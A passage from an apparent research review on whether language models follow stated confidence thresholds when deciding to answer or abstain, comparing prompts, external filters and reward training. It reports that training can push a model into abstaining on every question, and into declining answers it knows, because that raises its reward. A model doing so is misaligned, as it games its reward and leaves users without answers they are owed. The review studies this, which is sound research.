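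This is fairly strong evidence that these models barely use the threshold, since they no longer had to estimate anything. It isn't conclusive, because the responses of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability. A gradual response to the threshold also scores low on this scale, even if it is centred on the right value. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt gave only the numbers and no real question.

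Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored much higher, 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on real questions. Evidently, a model that can apply a rule to a supplied number may not apply it to its own answers.

These results may not carry over to the largest models. Moon tested none above 32 billion parameters and used only short factual questions. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at a penalty of 3 under the rule alone, while all 12 smaller checkpoints scored below zero. Kalai and colleagues' four models also responded to the threshold in the right direction, unlike Moon's small models. But large models can still follow the threshold imprecisely. Moon cites *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

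Moon's abstention rates also depend on the grader. Under the rule alone, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and the grader counted another 7.7% that did not. A program that searched the first sentence for set phrases found almost no abstentions for three of the four model families. A benchmark that checks compliance therefore needs an explicit definition of abstention.

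### Announcing payoffs and asking for confidence

Some prompts give a model more help deciding whether to answer. In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the prompt requires the model to state its confidence, gives the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, a second prompt forces an answer.

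In the main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. Answering then pays only if:

p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 70%

The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. The last column applies the announced payoffs to the published rates:

| Model | Prompt | Answered | Wrong among those answered | Right answers withheld | Score |
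|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | May say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May say "I don't know" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 16.4% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 12.1% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | May say "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 99.4% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 19.5% | 0.21 |
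| Any model | Always abstains | 0% | None answered | 100% | 0.40 |

I-CALM made the models considerably more careful than the question alone did. Given only the question, GPT-5 mini answered nearly everything and got 53.3% of its answers wrong. I-CALM also led Llama to answer more often than the simpler prompt, which made it abstain on almost every question. Yet all three models scored below 0.40 under I-CALM, so they would have scored higher under the payoffs in their prompt by always abstaining. In the table, only GPT-5 mini with the simpler prompt clearly outscored always abstaining, and it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

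Zong and colleagues judge I-CALM by a different measure, the share of wrong answers the model withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. The score is 1 if the model withholds all its wrong answers and no right ones, and 0 if abstaining is unrelated to whether the answer is right. GPT-5 mini scored 0.44 with I-CALM and 0.35 with the simpler prompt. The measure is useful for comparing how well models choose which answers to withhold, but it doesn't show whether they abstain often enough for a given penalty.

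Each part of I-CALM affected how often GPT-5 mini answered. With all the parts included, the model answered 56% of questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. Without the five principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong. Removing the request for confidence reduced the share answered to 25%.

A test of extreme payoffs shows how loosely the model followed the numbers. Zong and colleagues raised one payoff at a time by a factor of 100:

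| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Wrong among those answered | Threshold the payoffs imply | Share answered (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 41.8% | 70% | 69% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 42.5% | 99.4% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | 28.5% | Never answer | 43% |

(The last two columns follow from the payoffs and from the other published rates.)

Multiplying the penalty by 100 made almost no difference. Increasing the reward for abstaining did make a difference, but the model still answered about 43% of the questions. It should have answered none, because abstaining then earned 40 points and a right answer only 1. In Moon's own tests, varying the reward for abstaining had little effect. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining matters more than the size of the reward.

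### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the threshold reliably, a program can do it instead. The model answers every question, a second step estimates the probability that each answer is right, and the program shows only the answers whose probability is above the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers shown.

Moon built such a filter from P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct, after correcting it with questions whose answers were known. The averages for the 12 checkpoints compare the filter with the rule plus the "I abstain" line:

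| Threshold | Answered with the line | Right among those | Answered with the filter | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At the 50% threshold, the filter scored about 0.13 points more per question than the models' own decisions. This advantage probably came from answering more questions rather than from choosing them better, because the filter's answers were not clearly more accurate when Moon compared equal numbers of answers. At 75%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

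Without the correction to its P(True) values, the filter scored below always abstaining at the 75% threshold. The correction worked less well on questions from a different dataset than the one used to set it. When Moon set it using TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and applied it to PopQA, the filter answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and again scored below always abstaining.

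In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) improved the estimates by training a separate selector. They had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then trained a copy of the model to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right. They compared the selector with a filter based on the original model's corrected P(True), using new questions and thresholds of 65% and 85%.

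The selector raised the average share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate on those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. That is about 26 right answers per 100 questions instead of 16, with between four and five wrong answers in both cases. Grading was automatic, using a list of accepted answers, and a partial human review supported the finding.

On NQ-Open, a different set of questions, the selector again did better than the simpler filter but scored lower than always abstaining would. In both studies, a filter worked on the kind of question used to set it up but failed when the questions changed. A developer would therefore need labelled examples that resemble users' questions.

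A simpler version of the same idea is to ask a model for its confidence and apply a cutoff afterwards. Zong and colleagues compared this with I-CALM when both methods gave the same number of answers. On their measure of how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, the cutoff did better for GPT-5 mini (0.48 to 0.44), while I-CALM did better for Gemini (0.38 to 0.33) and much better for Llama (0.49 to 0.28). They report an average improvement of 28.7% for I-CALM, but nearly all of it comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models.

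Adding a filter also makes the benchmark measure the model and filter together, which is appropriate only if users will get both.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can also try to train a model to follow the scoring rule. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. A three-way reward gives the most for a correct answer, less for abstaining and the least for an error. According to Terven and colleagues, the TruthRL method trains models this way with one fixed set of rewards and uses another model to check the answers.

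A model trained with a fixed reward learns a fixed level of caution. To follow an open rubric, a model must adjust its caution to the prompt, which seems harder to teach. Moon summarizes earlier results from Mohamadi, Wang and Li's *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), in which one model trained to respond to different stated penalties did so only weakly. Separate models, each trained for a single penalty, did better than an outside filter when penalties were high. Moon also reports that the training in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* left decisions insensitive to the stated threshold.

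Terven and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-14B to respond to the threshold, using three thresholds for training and two others for testing. Their score had the same break-even points as an error penalty. In one of their four versions, a control, the threshold varied in the prompts but the reward was always based on 75%. If the model had learned to use the threshold, matching the reward to the prompt should have beaten this control. None of the changes produced a consistent gain. The training used only 504 questions and 252 updates, so the result is weak evidence that a larger effort would fail.

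Training with abstention can also make a model collapse into always abstaining, according to Che and colleagues (2026), whose work Moon cites. Suppose an error loses 3 points and the model is right on 40% of its training questions. Answering everything earns an average of 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 points, so abstaining on everything is a large and easy improvement.

The collapse is then hard to reverse. If a model abstains 99% of the time on a question it could almost certainly answer, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain any answer. In the other groups, all eight responses earn the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

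Training on written examples avoids that problem, but the model may not correctly follow thresholds it wasn't trained on. Moon used 2,276 questions to teach OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, basing each target response on the model's estimated chance of being right. Afterwards, the model answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%. At 75%, it answered 1%. It declined about 95% of the questions it had originally answered correctly with an estimated chance of being right above 75%. Its accuracy when told never to abstain did not fall, so the training had not removed its knowledge of the answers.

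The learned caution was also fragile. Asking the model to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 92%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at the 30% threshold to 5% at the 75% threshold, but the same request made it answer 93%.

Such a model can still look like an improvement. On SimpleQA Verified, the first trained version abstained on every question at thresholds of 75% and 90%, which scores zero. The original OLMo 3 had scored −0.36 and −1.17 on a sample of the same questions. The higher score correctly reflects that abstaining does less harm than those errors, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned to judge its answers or has merely stopped giving them.

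### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues took another approach to help reasoning models act on the gaps they notice. They designed a reward called SURE, which rewards the right outcome and penalizes the model for continuing to reason after it has determined whether something essential is missing.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on a mix of about 60% unanswerable questions and 40% answerable ones. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. They report that the models kept their ability to answer. This matters because a model could have earned the outcome reward on about 60% of the training questions by abstaining on everything. If the models had started declining many answerable questions, their accuracy on those questions should have fallen, since abstaining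 on them counts as a failure.

The method addresses only part of the problem. A model can detect missing information by reading the question carefully, and the right decision doesn't depend on a penalty. A question about an award winner contains no such clue to whether the model's recall is reliable enough to answer. SURE is therefore evidence that training can help models act on gaps they have detected, but not that it can teach them to follow a threshold.

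### The objection that users don't state a threshold

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it must be before answering. A model could follow every threshold stated in a benchmark and still guess in ordinary conversations, and the benchmark would not detect that guessing.

Kalai and colleagues raise this objection themselves and agree that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. They reply that accuracy-based tests keep models permanently in exam mode. A student guesses in an exam, where a blank earns nothing, but not when a friend asks for directions. Stating the rule lets a model learn to guess when the prompt calls for it and be careful otherwise. They add that tests without a stated rule could measure whether a model recognizes which errors are serious, if someone can set a suitable penalty for each question.

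The reply explains how a model could be both accurate in tests and careful with users, but it doesn't show that stating rules in tests will make models careful with users. Moon's training experiment gives some evidence that caution learned under one kind of prompt may not carry over to another. After learning to abstain under stated thresholds, OLMo 3 abstained about 7 points less often when the prompt stated no rule, because its training examples without a rule always gave an answer.

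Kalai and colleagues' own results also support this. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored much lower when the prompt did not state the scoring rule. A user who simply asks a question gets the behaviour that produced the lower score, even if a wrong answer would harm them as much as a correct one would help.
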